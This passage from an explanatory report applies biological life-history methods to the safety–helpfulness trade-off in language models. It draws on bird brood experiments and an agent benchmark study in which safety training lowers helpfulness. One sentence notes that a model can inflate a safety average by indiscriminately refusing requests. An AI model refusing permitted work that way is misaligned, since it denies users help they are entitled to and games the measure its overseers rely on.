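Suppose a biologist measures each bird's total A with random error, giving a proxy P. The reliability q is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in A, so Var(P) = 4/q. Linear adjustment subtracts the part of the covariance that P predicts, leaving

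cov(R, S) − cov(R, P)cov(S, P)/Var(P).

Random error does not covary with either trait, so cov(R, P) equals cov(R, A), which is bVa = 0.5 × 4 = 2. In the same way, cov(S, P) = (1 − b)Va = 2. The remaining covariance is therefore

0.74 − (2 × 2)/(4/q) = 0.74 − q.

The trade-off appears only if q exceeds 0.74, so the proxy's correlation with the true total must be above 0.86. The adjustment also reduces each trait's variance from 1.26 to 1.26 − q, which gives the partial correlations below.

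| Reliability, q | Remaining covariance | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.74 | +0.59 |
| 0.5 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.44 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −1 |

Even at a reliability of 0.9, an exact trade-off looks moderate. The threshold also rises when individuals differ less in allocation. Halving the variance of the share would raise the threshold from 0.74 to 0.87.

Some measures of acquisition fall far short of this. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) cite pooled data from five large studies in which people's self-reported diets explained less than 10% of the variance in their true energy intake. Other measures capture only one source of acquisition. In *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, Pilakouta, Hanlon and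 Smiseth (2024) ran eight analyses of burying beetle parents with and without adjusting for body size, which partly reflects how well a beetle ate as a larva. They caution that other sources of variation in acquisition probably remained unmeasured.

Capability scores may work better. If the twelve capability benchmarks used by Ren and colleagues correlate because they all measure the ability that matters here, their average correlation implies that a single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.675, which would be too low for the patchy island. The average of all twelve would have a reliability of about 0.96. But tests of knowledge and reasoning could correlate closely with one another and still fail to measure, for example, how well a model judges what a user intends.

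Collecting more data does not solve the problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, while adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. A larger sample would not remove the bias left by the unreliable ratings. It would estimate the biased correlation more precisely, making the false association more likely to be statistically significant.

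Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability. Zoh and colleagues show that this result depends on giving the confounder and the suspected cause the same reliability. If only the confounder's reliability varies, the false association shrinks steadily as reliability rises, just as 0.74 − q does, so even a mediocre measure of the confounder is better than none.

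Statistical models that allow for measurement error can correct the adjustment if the investigator knows the reliability. On the patchy island, they divide the amount subtracted, q, by the reliability. The result is 1, which leaves the correct covariance of −0.26. But a wrong guess at the reliability can make a trade-off appear where none exists. In the earlier population where raising young cost nothing, the whole covariance of 0.74 came from differences in general quality. Ordinary adjustment for a noisy measure of quality leaves 0.74(1 − q), which is never negative. If the reliability is 0.9 and the investigator assumes 0.7, the corrected adjustment removes too much and leaves −0.21.

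### Totals built from the scores themselves

Without a good measure of capability, an investigator might use the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness instead. This guarantees a correlation of −1 among models with the same sum, as it would among students with the same combined mark in history and chemistry. Linear adjustment for the sum also gives −1, because what remains of the two scores must add up to zero for every model. That happens to be correct on the patchy island, but the method also gives −1 in the population where raising young involved no trade-off.

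The problem is less obvious with more than two scores. Subtracting each individual's average score leaves remainders that sum to zero. If p scores are equally variable and have one common cause but are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between any two remainders is therefore −1/(p − 1), which is −1 for two scores and −0.11 for ten.

Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade offs and individual quality*, found a bias of about this size in simulations of ten athletic events. Adjusting for the first principal component of the ten results shifted the correlations by an average of −0.11. They also analysed 611 college decathletes, whose results were positively correlated for all 45 pairs of events. The same adjustment made almost all the correlations between throws, jumps and runs negative. With a method that corrects the bias, most of these correlations were very small, and the correlation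 between speed over 100 metres and 1,500 metres was −0.07.

The capability measure must therefore be built independently of both scores, although it will usually correlate with them. Ren and colleagues met this condition by using separate benchmarks for capability and safety. An average of safety benchmarks that includes both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones would not meet it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also advise against such averages, because a model can raise its average by indiscriminately refusing more requests.

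### Comparisons within families and repeated measurements

Fixed effects for model family avoid the need for a capability score. The investigator subtracts each family's average from its members' scores and correlates the remainders. This removes everything the members share, measured or not.

Models in the same family may still differ in the main ways they acquired their capabilities. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, describe a model's abilities as the sum of a family effect and the effects of its size and amount of training data. They interpret the family effect as efficiency in turning those inputs into performance, and *Sloth* (2024) rests on a similar hypothesis. If they are right, subtracting family averages removes differences in efficiency but leaves differences in size, so a positive correlation across small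 and large models of one family could still hide a trade-off. Grouping variants by source model also removes the differences in size, because the variants in each group start from the same trained model.

Mixed models separate the covariance into two levels and keep both. Lasting differences between individuals give the among-individual part, and deviations from each individual's own average give the within-individual part. This is the same split as the earlier one between prompts and responses. Estimating both parts together prevents chance variation in a few measurements from being mistaken for a lasting difference between individuals.

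In *Of Uberfleas and Krakens*, Careau and Wilson (2017) recommend mixed models for detecting trade-offs because a trade-off can appear either among individuals or within them. In the familiar case of houses and cars, lasting differences in wealth hide the trade-off among individuals. They simulated the opposite case with krakens, which are mythical giant squid. Slender krakens swim faster and broad ones are stronger, so speed and strength are negatively correlated among individuals. But each kraken is both faster and stronger when it is in good physical condition, so the correlation within individuals is positive. In *The behaviour–performance continuum*, Careau, Agnani and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in wild white-footed mice. Mice with a stronger grip tend to sprint more slowly, but when a mouse grips harder than usual, it also tends to sprint faster than usual.

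The investigator therefore needs to know what varies between individuals and what varies within them. If the individuals are source models and the repeated measurements are variants with different weights on harmlessness, the trade-off should appear within individuals. If the repeated measurements are checkpoints, the within-individual correlation also reflects the general benefits of training and may be positive for that reason.

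Careau and Wilson also warn against using each individual's best result, especially when some individuals have had more attempts than others. Developers who report only the best of several training runs create the same problem.

### When capability is a bad control

Even a perfectly measured capability score can mislead, because safety training can change capability. The score is then partly a result of what the investigator wants to study. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training restored the safety of models that had been trained to reason, but made their reasoning worse.

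Suppose each unit of safety training raises harmlessness by one point and lowers capability by half a point, and helpfulness equals final capability plus luck. Each unit then lowers helpfulness by half a point. But among models with the same final capability, helpfulness differs only by luck, so the partial correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness is zero and hides this loss. The better control is the source model's capability before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the loss as any fall in reasoning performance from that baseline.

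A different problem arises when developers with more computing power also spend more on safety. Suppose capability is the sum of a developer's budget and its technical skill, which are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Larger budgets pay for more safety work, and greater skill produces more helpful models:

helpfulness = capability + skill + luck and harmlessness = capability + budget + luck.

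If the two luck terms are independent and also have a variance of 1, helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of +0.67. Adjusting for capability changes it to −0.33, even though there is no trade-off in this example. Among developers of equally capable models, the richer ones must be less skilled, so their models tend to be safer but less helpful. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) includes this structure among its examples of bad controls. Adjusting for budget as well would bring the correlation to zero, and training compute might serve as a rough measure of budget.

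Some causes of good performance are part of what the investigator wants to understand. Walker and Caddigan argue that studies of athletes should adjust for differences in training and diet but not for bodily traits that help in several events. These traits are hard to separate from training because naturally gifted athletes may attract better coaches. For language models, what to adjust for depends on the question. A study of what one source model can achieve should hold the model's judgement about requests fixed, but a study of whether future models can improve on both objectives should not.

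### Looking at the best models instead of the average

Frontier estimation uses the best pairs of scores that any model has reached, rather than the average trend. The simplest version keeps only the models that no other model beats on both scores. This selection by itself makes harmlessness fall as helpfulness rises among the remaining models, so the slope is not evidence of a trade-off. Walker and Caddigan make a similar objection to studies that include only top athletes.

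Quantile regression avoids this automatic slope. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate what post-trained models can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. For each benchmark, the paper fits a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at each level of compute. The fitting method penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for being one point below a model's score as for being one point above it.

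They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum partly because the maximum tends to rise as developers release more models, even if the models are no better overall. The maximum can also depend on one suspicious result. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tests, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues studied one benchmark at a time. To look for a trade-off, an investigator could estimate the 98th percentile of helpfulness for each combination of compute and harmlessness, and check whether it falls as harmlessness rises at a given level of compute. The estimate has to account for compute because looking at the best models does not by itself remove the masking. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the 98th percentile of one rises with the other as fast as the average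 does.

The estimated frontier also depends on which models exist. If no developer has tried to build a model that is both very cautious and very helpful, that corner of the plot will be empty and can look impossible to reach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could lie higher if a better training method is rare in their data. On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period's models held in the next period to within two percentage points, but on difficult mathematics problems the boundary kept rising.

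### What each method can establish

If the correlation is positive after any of these adjustments, a trade-off is still possible because some differences in acquisition may remain. The table shows what a negative correlation would support and what assumptions that conclusion would require.

| Method | Main assumptions | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or partial correlation | The capability measure contains neither score and predates safety training. No other cause links the scores among equally capable models. | A trade-off at a given level of capability |
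| Fixed effects for source model | Variants differ in the balance between objectives, not in data quality or length of training. | A trade-off in post-training those source models |
| Mixed model | The repeated measurements are comparable, and the investigator knows what varies at each level. | A trade-off at the level where the balance varies |
| Frontier estimation with compute held fixed | Developers have seriously tried every combination of the two objectives, and compute captures the main differences in acquisition. | A limit on what developers have achieved so far with that much compute |

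## How biologists expose hidden trade-offs by experiment

Statistical adjustment works only if the investigator knows which differences in acquisition matter and can measure them well. Biologists can often avoid this problem by changing one trait in randomly chosen animals. Random choice spreads well-fed and badly fed animals across the groups, so differences in food can't consistently favour one group. Cox and Calsbeek (2010), who studied wild lizards, argue that accurately measuring how much reproduction reduces survival often requires such an experiment.

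### Four kinds of evidence

In 1985 the biologist David Reznick reviewed attempts to measure the cost of reproduction and sorted them by method into four groups. The first two, observed correlations and genetic correlations, relate reproduction to a possible cost, such as lower survival, without changing either. In the third, manipulation, the investigator changes reproduction directly and measures the response. In the fourth, a selection experiment, the investigator breeds from animals with a particular trait for several generations and records what else changes.

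The methods differ in what they hold equal, and so in what can still mislead the investigator.

| Method | What it holds equal | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | Nothing, unless the investigator adjusts for it | Any difference in acquisition |
| Manipulation | On average, everything that differed beforehand, if the assignment is random | Side effects, and changes larger than any in nature |
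| Genetic correlation | On average, differences that animals do not inherit | Inherited differences in acquisition |
| Selection experiment | The ancestry and living conditions of the lines | Genetic changes other than the intended one |

Reznick argued that only genetic correlations and selection experiments properly test theories about evolution, because such theories concern trade-offs with a genetic basis. Only a small minority of the studies in the review used these methods. Reznick was not judging the value of the other methods, and the ranking changes when the problem is masking, because a randomised manipulation balances even inherited differences in acquisition between the groups.

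Edward and Chapman (2011), in *Mechanisms underlying reproductive trade-offs*, distinguish physiological costs, which affect an individual when it reproduces more, from evolutionary costs, which appear as inherited differences between individuals. They say it isn't yet clear whether the same mechanisms produce both, and they recommend combining the methods.

### Moving eggs and chicks between nests

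The best-known experiment changes how many chicks a pair of birds has to feed. Researchers randomly assign nests to three groups. They add eggs or chicks to the nests in one group, remove some from the nests in another, and use the rest as controls. They either leave the control nests alone or swap equal numbers of young between them, so that those parents also rear foster chicks but have no extra work. They may then record how often the parents bring food. To measure the effect on survival, they return the following year and count how many parents are still alive.

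Random assignment matters because natural brood size partly reflects the quality of the parents. Suppose an investigator added chicks to the smallest broods and took them from the largest. If birds in poor condition lay fewer eggs, the parents given extra chicks would already be the weakest, and raising extra chicks would look more harmful than it is. The review *Trade-offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) excluded such experiments.

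The acquisition-allocation model shows why a random change exposes the trade-off. Suppose an experimenter could raise the share of food that goes to reproduction by an amount d in a random half of the birds. Their average reproduction would be a × d higher than the other half's, and their average survival a × d lower, where a is the average total food. On the patchy island, where a is 10, raising the share by 0.05 would move an average of half a unit of food per bird from survival to reproduction. The variance in total food, which produced the correlation of +0.59 among the undisturbed birds, doesn't affect these average differences. It only makes the birds' results more scattered, so the experimenter needs a larger sample.

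Giving all parents the same task is not enough to expose a hidden trade-off. Pilakouta and colleagues gave their burying beetles 15 larvae per parent and carcasses of about the same weight, yet parents that cared for their larvae longer also lived longer afterwards. The beetles determined how long they stayed, so hidden differences in quality could have affected both care and lifespan.

### Opposite signs in the same kind of bird

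*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) compares 58 estimates from experiments that changed brood size with 20 from observational studies of natural variation, covering 30 species of wild birds. Each estimate gives the change in the log odds that a parent survives to the next year as the number of young increases. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying.

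They measured the increase in young in three ways. The bracketed p-values in the table test whether each effect differs from zero, and the last column tests whether the two effects differ from each other.

| Increase in number of young | Effect after manipulation | Effect in natural variation | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One egg or chick | −0.05 (p = 0.25) | +0.07 (p = 0.16) | 0.0007 |
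| One standard deviation for the species | −0.07 (p = 0.12) | +0.11 (p = 0.06) | 0.0065 |
| The species' average clutch | −0.27 (p = 0.02) | +0.39 (p = 0.02) | 0.0005 |

On every scale, extra young reduced survival in the experiments, while parents with naturally larger clutches survived better. The two effects clearly differ on all three scales, but each is clearly different from zero only on the proportional scale. There, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to −0.04 for manipulations and from 0.06 to 0.71 for natural variation. The proportional scale suits this comparison because average clutches ranged from 2 to 11 eggs, and one more chick is far more work for parents of two than for parents of eleven.

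Suppose that half the parents with an average brood survive the year. Doubling their broods would reduce survival to about 43%, whereas about 60% of parents that naturally had twice the average would survive. Adding one chick to a brood of five would have a much smaller effect, reducing survival from 50% to about 48.6%.

Winder and colleagues treat the positive effect as a measure of parental quality and describe it as similar in size to the negative effect in the experiments. But parents with naturally large broods also have to rear them, so the positive effect is what remains after subtracting the harm from rearing. If that harm is the same as in the experiments, the advantage of higher quality must be about 0.66, the sum of the remaining 0.39 and the 0.27 lost to rearing. The advantage could be smaller if each chick does less harm to birds that lay large clutches, which Winder and colleagues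 could not test with their data.

The comparison is imperfectly matched because Winder and colleagues found observational studies for only ten of the 28 species in the experiments, plus close relatives of another six. They also suggest that birds may lay fewer eggs in the year before they die, so approaching death could explain some of the link between small clutches and poor survival. Differences in condition would still be hiding a trade-off in that case, but the differences would be temporary.

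### Costs within and beyond the natural range

The paper's title seems to contradict its experimental result. Winder and colleagues accept that rearing more young harms the parents, but conclude that the harm is too small to explain why birds of the same species don't lay more eggs. They reached this conclusion by projecting lifetime reproduction for imaginary populations with different clutch sizes and survival rates, adding one to five chicks to every brood.

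A small drop in survival matters little because the extra chicks can outweigh it. For example, a bird with a 50% chance of surviving each year breeds twice on average, so with five chicks a year it rears ten. If one extra chick each year lowers the log odds of survival by 0.05, the bird breeds about 1.95 times and rears 11.7 chicks. Even if the log odds fall by 0.15, close to the edge of the confidence interval, it rears 11.2. However, Winder and colleagues report that this larger drop reduced fitness in almost all their projections, so its exact size still matters. The projections also leave out other harms, such as weaker chicks or smaller broods in later years.

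Winder and colleagues go further and argue that costs appear only when an experiment pushes birds beyond their natural limits. Their main evidence is that each added chick had the largest effect in species with the smallest clutches. The same pattern could arise without a threshold if the cost depends on the proportional increase in brood size, as in the last row of the table. One extra chick would then lower the log odds by about 0.14 in a species that lays two eggs and by 0.02 in one that lays eleven. They also fitted straight lines, which cannot show where a cost begins, and they acknowledge that the true relationship may be curved.

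Caution about these experiments is still sound. In Nur's model, each bird lays the number of eggs that suits its own condition. An experimenter who adds three chicks forces the bird into a situation it would have avoided, which may reduce its survival much more than breeding does in any undisturbed bird. The experiment shows that effort and survival compete at that level of effort, but not that this competition explains why one undisturbed bird has more chicks than another. To test that, investigators need to make small increases and decreases in brood size, within the range that birds choose for themselves. Similarly, if developers trained a language model to refuse nearly everything, its loss of helpfulness would be poor evidence of how much a slightly more cautious model would lose.

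Short experiments may also miss harm that builds up. Winder and colleagues cite an experiment on jackdaws in which enlarging broods reduced survival only when the investigators did it year after year. But the experiment had no group whose broods were enlarged in just one year, so it could not separate the effect of repetition from that of one hard season.

### Whether parents really work harder

An experimenter can set the number of chicks in a brood but not how hard the parents work. McKinnon and colleagues examined how parents respond to a change in brood size, using 313 estimates from 62 experiments on 31 species. They measured the change in feeding behaviour in standard deviations and counted it as positive if parents worked harder for larger broods or less hard for smaller ones.

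Parents responded in the expected direction to both treatments, but more strongly to brood reductions (0.47) than to enlargements (0.36), a difference of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.21). Larger changes in brood size produced larger responses, and the response grew about twice as fast for reductions as for enlargements.

Life-history theory could explain this asymmetry. If each additional hour of work harms a parent more than the one before, parents should be reluctant to add hours and readier to cut them. But McKinnon and colleagues found little other evidence of such harm. For example, longer-lived species have more future breeding to protect, so they should respond less to enlargements and more to reductions. However, adult survival explained almost none of the variation between estimates.

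Another possible explanation is that removing chicks changes more than the workload. In the wild, chicks often disappear because a predator has taken them. Parents that return to a smaller brood may act as if a predator were nearby and protect themselves by visiting less often. The remaining chicks are also worth less effort if the predator is likely to come back. Adding chicks has no comparable effect, because the number of chicks in a nest never increases naturally after hatching. The stronger response to reductions could therefore reflect fear of predators rather than the strain of the work.

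The estimated effect on parents' effort also depends on how effort is measured. Brood size clearly affected how often parents fed their young (0.45), but had no clear effect on the total mass of food they delivered (0.13, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.44). Only 27 of the estimates were for mass, but parents may have made more trips by accepting smaller, closer prey. If so, the experiments increased effort less than the number of visits suggests.

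This could help explain why parents' survival fell so little. Brood size affects survival partly through effort, so a weak effect could mean that effort does little to reduce survival or that the parents barely increased their effort. To tell which, researchers have to measure effort and survival in the same birds. According to McKinnon and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis found only 11 studies that had done so. They also suspect that many researchers exclude a nest if a parent dies while feeding the young, which would remove some of the deaths that researchers need to count.

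Other ways of changing parental effort have similar problems. Extra testosterone can reduce care, but it also increases courtship. Small weights or clipped feathers make flying harder for one parent, but they can also affect its immune system and often lead its partner to provide more care. A drop in survival or care after these treatments could therefore have several causes.

### Changing eggs directly

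Experiments on lizards come closer to changing allocation itself. Around 1990, the biologist Barry Sinervo developed ways to change the size of lizard eggs. One method was to destroy some of the follicles, the structures in the ovary that grow into eggs, so that the mother had the same reserves but fewer eggs to fill. If egg size and number compete for those reserves, the remaining eggs should grow larger. Sinervo and Paul Licht found that they did in side-blotched lizards. They also gave some females a hormone that makes more follicles develop, and these females laid more but smaller eggs. Changing egg number in both directions helps because a side effect of surgery could hardly explain both results.

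The trade-off between egg size and number does not appear in every population. In *Clutch Frequency Affects the Offspring Size-Number Trade-Off in Lizards*, Wang, Xia and Ji (2011) destroyed follicles in female *Eremias argus* lizards from two Chinese populations that lay eggs at different frequencies. The remaining eggs grew larger in females from Gonghe but not in those from Handan. Perhaps females that will soon breed again save the spare yolk for their next clutch, so the trade-off is between clutches rather than within one.

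The Handan females also show how an observed pattern can suggest a trade-off between egg number and egg size that an experiment does not confirm. Undisturbed Gonghe females laid many small eggs in their first clutch and fewer, larger ones in their second, and Handan females showed a similar seasonal shift. Reducing the number of eggs did not make them larger in Handan females, so something else that changes with the season may have caused their shift.

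Sinervo also used a syringe to remove yolk from eggs after the mother had laid them. *Maternal investment and early thermal conditions affect performance and antipredator responses* (2024) describes a version of this experiment with two species of skink. The researchers assigned eggs from the same clutch to different treatments where they could, which helps to balance differences between mothers. They compared the eggs that lost yolk with sham controls, which went through a similar procedure without losing any, to separate the effect of less yolk from that of handling. They did not add yolk to any eggs because reusing the syringe risked infecting them.

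Removing yolk shows how much hatching from a smaller egg harms a young lizard, but not that a mother must make her eggs smaller to lay more of them. The removed yolk does not go into another egg. To establish a trade-off, the experimenter has to change one trait and see whether the other responds.

### Changing the food supply

Food experiments change how much animals acquire rather than how they allocate it, so their results need a different interpretation. In an experiment described by McKinnon and colleagues, female eastern bluebirds that received extra food during their first brood were more likely to attempt a second that season. Observational studies of other birds had found that parents that worked harder on the first brood were no less likely to try again, perhaps because parents in good condition did both.

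The bluebird experiment shows only that food limits second broods. McKinnon and colleagues take the result as evidence that the energy used to raise the first brood prevents some females from breeding again. That is plausible, but extra food could increase the number of second broods even if caring for the first had no effect on them. A stronger test would vary both the size of the first brood and the food supply, and check whether a larger first brood reduces the chance of a second by less when females get extra food.

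An experiment on Palestine sunbirds gives clearer evidence because the adults eat different food from their chicks. The researchers provided extra food that the parents ate but never gave to their young. The parents then needed less time to feed themselves, so females spent more time feeding their chicks and males spent more time defending the nest. Chicks whose parents had the richer food gained more weight than those in the control group. Since the chicks ate none of the extra food, they must have benefited from a change in their parents' behavior. This strongly suggests that parents feeding themselves use time they could otherwise spend on care.

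Animals can also undo part of a food treatment. In Richardson and Smiseth's experiment, female beetles that went without food for a week before breeding gained more weight while breeding than females that had eaten, probably because they ate more of the carcass. The treatment therefore changed how the females used the carcass as well as how much food they started with. An experimenter who assumed that the two groups differed only in their starting reserves would have misread any later difference between them.

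### Genetic correlations and selection

Reznick preferred genetic evidence, but it has not settled whether reproduction and survival compete. Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs...?*, collected 543 genetic correlations between survival and other traits, such as growth and fertility, from 58 studies of 37 animal species. They expected a negative average but found one of about +0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.31 on the transformed scale they used. For survival and fertility alone, the average was about +0.22.

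Results vary widely around the average. Chang and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a similar new study could be almost anywhere from about −0.76 to +0.88. Small studies tended to report somewhat larger correlations. When the researchers adjusted for this, the average dropped to 0.11 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

The positive average could mean either that more genes affect acquisition than allocation, as Houle argued, or that survival and the other traits seldom compete. The choice of studies may also have hidden some trade-offs. About nine in ten of the correlations came from laboratories, where animals usually have unlimited food, and the researchers left out measurements from starving animals. They cite two studies, one of oysters and one of seed beetles, in which the genetic correlation between lifespan and fertility changed from positive to negative when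 food was scarce.

Selection experiments give more direct evidence because the investigator changes the population instead of only describing it. In 1981, Rose and Charlesworth reported breeding fruit flies only from older adults, generation after generation. Flies that died early or stopped laying left no descendants, so genes that favoured late reproduction became more common. Edward and Chapman report that the selected flies laid fewer eggs early in life.

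Differences in acquisition should have produced the opposite result. If the flies that still laid well in old age had simply been better at gathering or using food, their descendants should have laid more eggs when young too. A short experiment might miss a trade-off, however. Edward and Chapman note that in some experiments the genetic correlation between two traits changed from positive to negative as selection continued.

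But harmful mutations could also explain the fall in early laying. Eggs from young flies contributed nothing to the next generation, so mutations that reduced only early laying could spread. Early laying would then decline even if it did not compete with late laying or survival. Similarly, breeding from young flies often shortens lifespan, but this could happen because mutations that harm only old flies spread.

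Sgrò and Partridge addressed this problem in 1999 by preventing egg production in female flies from lines they had selected for early or late reproduction. If the early-reproducing lines had merely accumulated mutations that kill older flies, they should still have died sooner. Instead, the difference in death rates between the lines disappeared, which suggests that the early-reproducing flies had been dying sooner because of the eggs they laid.

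## One agent benchmark in which the sign reverses

Winder and colleagues compared natural clutches with manipulated broods by combining studies of different bird species. Plaut's 2026 experiment on language-model agents allows a closer comparison, because the same two evaluators scored both existing models and variants that Plaut trained. The safer existing open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) tend to be more helpful, but the safer trained variants are less helpful.

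### The benchmark and the training runs

Plaut's 144 simulated tasks come from a benchmark called ToolEmu and cover 36 sets of tools, from bank accounts to smart locks. Another language model simulates the tools and creates situations in which a careless agent is likely to go wrong. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes one task in which the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses.

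Many benchmarks lack ToolEmu's separate 0-to-3 scores for safety and helpfulness. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure only safety, while 12 report safety and usefulness separately. They also note that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were realistic risks, so its safety scores contain many false alarms.

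The four source models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Phi 4 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Plaut collected 27 models' attempts at the tasks and used DPO to train the source models towards higher-scoring attempts. Each source model went through five training schedules: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both at once. Plaut ran each schedule with two settings of β, the constant that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point in each stage. Plaut tested the resulting 40 combinations on 72 tasks, using three random seeds.

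The two evaluators were Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and Plaut tested each variant with the one that had not scored its training data. A variant therefore could not do well just by learning the quirks of its training evaluator.

### Safety gains that survive helpfulness training

Plaut mainly wanted to know whether a second stage of training would undo the first. For safety, the measure of persistence is

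(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

Persistence is 0 if helpfulness training completely reverses the earlier safety training, and 1 if it leaves safety unchanged. For example, with the lower β, Phi 4's average safety score was 1.55 after helpfulness training, 2.66 after safety training, and 2.39 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence was (2.39 − 1.55)/(2.66 − 1.55), or 0.76.

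Across the four source models, safety persistence averaged 0.84 at both settings of β. Helpfulness persistence, measured the same way with the stages reversed, averaged 0.11 and 0.04 at the two settings, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

This does not show that safety and helpfulness are compatible, because the helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut doubts this but could not rule it out. The published scores give the possibility some support, since helpfulness training alone barely changed the source models' average helpfulness, although it recovered an average of 0.14 helpfulness points when applied after safety training.

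### Three correlations from one benchmark

The table compares the relation between helpfulness and safety at three levels. Here, "existing" models are those that Plaut tested without training them further.

| What each point represents | Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, from the pooled training data | Not specified | About 0.1 in size (R² = 0.01) |
| One of 19 existing open-weight models | Qwen 3 32B | +0.88 |
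| One of 19 existing open-weight models | GPT-5 mini | +0.66 |
| One of 28 existing models, including OpenAI's | Qwen 3 32B | +0.39 |
| One of 28 existing models, including OpenAI's | GPT-5 mini | +0.53 |
| One of 40 trained variants, as changes from its source model | Average of both | −0.88 (R² = 0.77) |

Plaut reports the two R² values. The correlations for existing models and the further correlations below for Plaut's models were calculated for this reference from Plaut's tables of scores.

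Ten of the 19 open-weight rows are versions of Qwen 3 models that differ in numerical precision or in whether the model "thinks" before acting, so the rows are not independent. Averaging the versions of each model leaves 13 models, with correlations of +0.89 under Qwen's scores and +0.53 under GPT-5 mini's.

When we compare each trained variant only with others from the same source model, as in the fixed-effects method, the correlation is −0.91, so differences between the source models do not explain the negative correlation. Much of it comes from the contrast between the eight variants trained only on helpfulness and the 32 that had some safety training. Among those 32, the correlation is −0.54, so the trade-off is still visible but much less regular than the overall figure suggests.

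### Acquisition and allocation in the same data

The acquisition-allocation model offers a simple explanation for the reversal. Existing open-weight models differ in general ability, which raises both scores. Safety training starts from a fixed source model and mostly changes its balance between acting and holding back. Plaut found that none of the open-weight models did well on safety, so they probably differed little in this balance before training.

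The Qwen 3 models provide a more direct test, because thinking gives a model more computation to spend on a task, much as extra food gives a bird more to divide. With thinking turned on, Qwen 3 8B's helpfulness rose from 2.26 to 2.67 and its safety from 1.55 to 1.74, according to the Qwen evaluator. Across five such pairs of versions, each scored by both evaluators, helpfulness and safety both rose in nine of the ten comparisons. Thinking therefore tends to raise both scores, while safety training usually raises one and lowers the other. This supports the explanation better than the correlation across models does, because the versions in each pair differ in little else.

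Adding the OpenAI models lowers the correlation between safety and helpfulness under Qwen's scores from +0.88 to +0.39. GPT-5 and its close relatives scored between 2.24 and 2.62 for safety on Qwen's scale, while no existing open-weight model exceeded 1.80. Yet several open-weight models were more helpful than any of these OpenAI models. A single measure of general ability can't explain this pattern. Better safety training could, as could a skill that matters more for safety than for helpfulness, such as noticing missing information.

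The amount of helpfulness lost for each point of safety gained also varied. When GPT-5 mini supplied the training scores and Qwen the test scores, the variants gained an average of 0.73 points of safety and lost 0.66 of helpfulness. With the roles reversed, they gained 0.60 and lost only 0.24. One Phi 4 variant in this second group improved on both, from 2.20 to 2.30 for helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 for safety. Because the swap changed both the training data and the evaluator, it is unclear which of them reduced the trade-off.

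### Could the evaluators or the sample explain it?

If an attempt seems good overall, an evaluator may give it higher scores on every criterion. This halo effect could make helpfulness and safety scores rise together across models even if the two were unrelated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research recommending that evaluators judge each criterion separately to reduce the effect. Plaut's evaluators did so, but the same overall impression can still raise both scores.

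A halo effect cannot explain the reversal, however. The same evaluators scored the trained variants, and the correlation there was still strongly negative, although a halo would have pushed it upwards. The positive relation also appears outside ToolEmu. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used a separate evaluator for task completion, which did not see the safety verdict and was told to disregard safety. Across 12 agents, those with lower attack success rates also completed more tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.853 between attack success and completion.

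The evaluators could instead have exaggerated the trade-off among trained variants. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording can sway language models that judge safety, and safety training might make an agent more apologetic. ToolEmu partly guards against this by instructing the evaluator to judge the actions an agent carried out, not its final reply. False alarms are harder to dismiss, because an agent that does less gives the evaluator fewer actions to flag by mistake, so some of the gain in safety may not be real.

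Small errors are also a concern because the 19 open-weight rows all have safety scores between 1.23 and 1.80 on Qwen's scale. Random errors would weaken a correlation, not create one as high as +0.88, but a single unusual model could have a large effect. Llama 3.2 3B is the obvious candidate because it is far less helpful than the rest, but it is not responsible for the correlations, which are still +0.86 and +0.72 without it.

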